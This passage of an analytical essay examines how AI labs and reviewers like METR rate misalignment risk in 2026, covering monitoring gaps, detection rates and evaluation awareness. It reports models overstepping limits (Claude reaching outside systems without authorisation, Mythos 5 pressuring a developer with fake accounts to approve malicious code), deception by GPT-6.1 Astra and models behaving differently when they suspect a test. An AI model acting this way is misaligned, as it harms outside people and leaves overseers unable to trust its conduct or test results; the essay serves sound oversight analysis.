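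That label also affects what models may do inside a laboratory, because laboratories use new models for their own coding and research before customers can buy them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review that takes place before staff start using a model. The report mainly assesses two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one called "Model 2". Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so its rating matters only inside the company, where outsiders can't easily check it.

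A rating can also determine whether a model needs more safeguards. Webull reports that Anthropic judged its models below the threshold for additional safeguards against automated AI research. The company was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer measured improvements in the models.

### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

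The rating that METR reviewed in October concerns misalignment, meaning a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Anthropic considered eight ways this could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or poisoning the data used to train its successors. It rated the risk as low for the models it had by July 15, 2026. In February it had called the risk "very low". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had given the same rating to the models of the previous summer. When Anthropic raised the rating to low, it thought the evidence could still support "very low", but it had seen models misbehave to finish difficult tasks.

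For each kind of misalignment, the argument combines three estimates: how likely it is to exist, how much harm it could do, and how likely Anthropic is to stop it in time. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, a set of tests called an alignment assessment, and monitoring of how models behave when staff use them.

Much of this depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, the lack of evidence of serious misconduct is a good sign. The detection rate matters here as much as it did for the Digital Apprentice, because Anthropic observed little serious misconduct and argued that its detection rate was high enough to make that observation reliable.

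Anthropic's risk report supports the argument partly with a kind of seeded check. Anthropic deliberately trained some models to misbehave, and their misconduct was easy to notice. But the result of such a check depends on how hard the planted cases are to notice, and a conspicuously bad model is probably an easy case.

thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including agents that ran without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. If nobody recorded or read a session, any misconduct in it can't be labeled. Anthropic also disclosed that it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. This makes the reasoning weaker evidence of what a model was trying to do, since training may have rewarded the model for how the reasoning looked. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, which outsiders would have struggled to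 discover.

### Who found the incidents

The most worrying evidence about the models' conduct came from five incidents in which Claude affected real people or systems. Four of them, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

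Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that Anthropic began this search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The fourth incident, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic noticed that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

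Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them (2%), and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The scan's scale is impressive, but four known incidents are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely. Finding all four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 47%. The four were also similar, so they are little evidence of how well the scan would find other kinds of misconduct. In addition, a Claude model judged which flagged transcripts were serious, and models tend to be lenient with work they recognise as their own.

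The fifth incident came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. That developer's approval decided whether the code counted as acceptable, so the model was putting pressure on a labeller.

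AISI published its account on August 4. Anthropic published its risk rating ten days later, before it had reviewed the AISI transcripts, so no one there had yet worked out what could be learned about the model from the worst runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) classifies the incidents as a failure of operational security combined with two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The label matters because a security failure calls for a better test environment, while an alignment issue is a reason to retrain the model or give it less freedom.

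The mixed classification seems fair. In the four misconfigured exercises, people had given Claude false information, so some of the fault was theirs, as it is when someone gives a coding agent an underspecified request. But the false information doesn't excuse everything. The Office of Rep. Casar quotes Anthropic's admission that Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then "convinced itself" that it was still in a simulation. In AISI's test, the internet connection was intentional, so a misconfiguration can't explain what the model did.

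### What METR could see and what it concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described their work as relatively lightweight. They therefore checked Anthropic's argument and its selection of evidence but did not relabel the underlying sessions.

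Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. Its comments before publication led to clearer wording and some improvements in method. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model might not cause a catastrophe for three broad reasons: it can't, it doesn't tend to try, or someone would stop it. Only the second is about good conduct. If the argument relies mostly on the first, the models are given autonomy largely because their capabilities are limited, and Anthropic has to make the case again whenever it builds a stronger model.

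This also limits how long the rating stays useful. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, less than four months after the date the report covers. We can't infer anything about a stronger model from a finding that the old one was too weak to do serious damage, though a good record of conduct might be some evidence about a successor trained in a similar way.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher level of risk, so their agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence. For example, a reader might start out 80% sure that the risk is low. If the reviewers would agree with "low" in 90% of cases where it was true, but also in 60% of cases where it was false, their agreement should raise the reader's confidence only to about 86%.

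The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep the examples private, since details about weaknesses in monitoring can be dangerous. But a reader who saw only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, and therefore also the claim that serious misconduct would have been discovered.

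METR (2026) had made a similar split judgment in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since. It thought the report was inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how people used its model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Fin similarly counts a customer's silence as a resolution.

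### When the model suspects a test

Even a complete record of test results may not describe how a model behaves in ordinary use, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, may be more common than the company believes. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

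An invented example shows how this can distort a record. A model misuses a password in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test cases, the log will record misuse in about 1.4% of them. If it suspects a test only 10% of the time in ordinary work, its misuse rate there will be about 9.1%. A promotion rule that allowed up to 2% misuse in tests would give this model more freedom.

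The model's suspicion also reduces the number of useful tests. A thousand tests without misconduct would normally imply a true rate below about 0.3%. If the model was unsuspecting in only 40 of them, those 40 alone would imply a rate below about 7%.

The 96% figure makes good test results harder to interpret, but it doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A model can consider the possibility, dismiss it and act as it would have anyway. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its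 real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The improvement could come from better training or from suspicion. XenoSpectrum reports that after the fake-accounts incident, Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed about which of these explained newer models' better behavior, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 went ahead with a real attack after convincing itself that nothing around it was real. A cybersecurity exercise can therefore overstate how readily a model would attack a system it believed to be real, while an alignment test understates other misconduct. Because these errors run in opposite directions, adding a fixed amount to every result would not correct them.

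UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Evaluation awareness mainly weakens the audits, so a laboratory has to rely more on monitoring. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the company's public evidence suggested. A laboratory could at least report results separately for tests where the model did and didn't mention a possible evaluation. It could also compare test results with a sample of real sessions that people labelled by the same rules.

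### The model OpenAI didn't release

A company's own labels can also count against it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back.

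The second problem bears directly on autonomy, because a model that exceeds its instructions does more damage the longer it works alone. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, but a better score on long tasks would have been a poor reason to give it more freedom.

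OpenAI had tightened its rules over the summer. According to its account of the work on Astra, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set higher safety standards. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin to use it. This matters because a decision not to sell a model doesn't by itself restrict what the model may do inside the company.

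The decision is fairly credible evidence that OpenAI's tests can produce an unwelcome result, since the company lost a product launch because of the label. OpenAI could much more easily have called the deception a quirk of the tests. Still, one rejected model doesn't show how many others passed because of doubtful labels. OpenAI also made the decision soon after a public incident, when releasing another badly behaved model would have been especially embarrassing.

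Outsiders can't judge from a phrase like "didn't quite meet the bar" how close the decision was. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, later had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. That is some independent support for the newer model, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI set the right bar for the older one.

### Outside review, raw records and published criteria

Outside review is the most familiar remedy, and METR has done several for Anthropic. The latest, from November 2026, is its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The table compares it with the two earlier reviews.

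| METR's review | What METR used | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research | The February report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
| November 2026, on automated research | A private version of the August report and extensive non-public data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

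Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating but disagreed with an important part of the basis for it. METR had the most access in November, and its disagreement then had the clearest practical consequence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a real check on the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

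METR's criticisms suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer that depends on a company for access has some reason to avoid a conclusion that would end the relationship, even if nobody mentions it.

Access to raw records addresses a different weakness. A reviewer who reads only the company's report can't find an incident that the company overlooked. For example, Anthropic found the January incident because it had to gather transcripts for somebody else, before METR had reviewed them. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team since October 15, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

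Giving METR more access doesn't necessarily give everyone else more information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that another expert might have judged differently.

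Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and also judge the evaluators. Even METR's Hugging Face report fell somewhat short of this standard, because it described the methods but didn't include the prompts.

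Of the three remedies, publishing the labelling criteria takes the least work and discloses the least confidential information. A laboratory could state what counts as deception, how it treats a missing answer, and what rate of misconduct would stop a release. Outsiders could then notice when a company changed a definition between two reports. However, they couldn't tell from the criteria alone whether anyone had applied them correctly, and a laboratory might train its models to meet them. The laboratory should publish the definitions and thresholds but keep the test cases private.

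Access to raw records is probably the most valuable of the three, provided the reviewers choose their own sample. They could label several hundred sessions by the published criteria without seeing the laboratory's labels, then report how often their labels differed from the laboratory's and in which direction. This would give readers an error rate for the labels, which none of METR's three verdicts provides, while revealing little about how the models work.

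Anthropic would still have to decide how to handle a disagreement with its reviewer. METR thought the July models might have crossed an early warning threshold, while Anthropic held that they had not reached the level that requires additional safeguards. Anthropic's label is the one that takes effect. Anthropic could commit in advance to treat a threshold as crossed whenever an outside reviewer with full access finds that plausible. A wrong label would then lead to some unnecessary safeguards, which Anthropic could remove once the two sides had settled the question.
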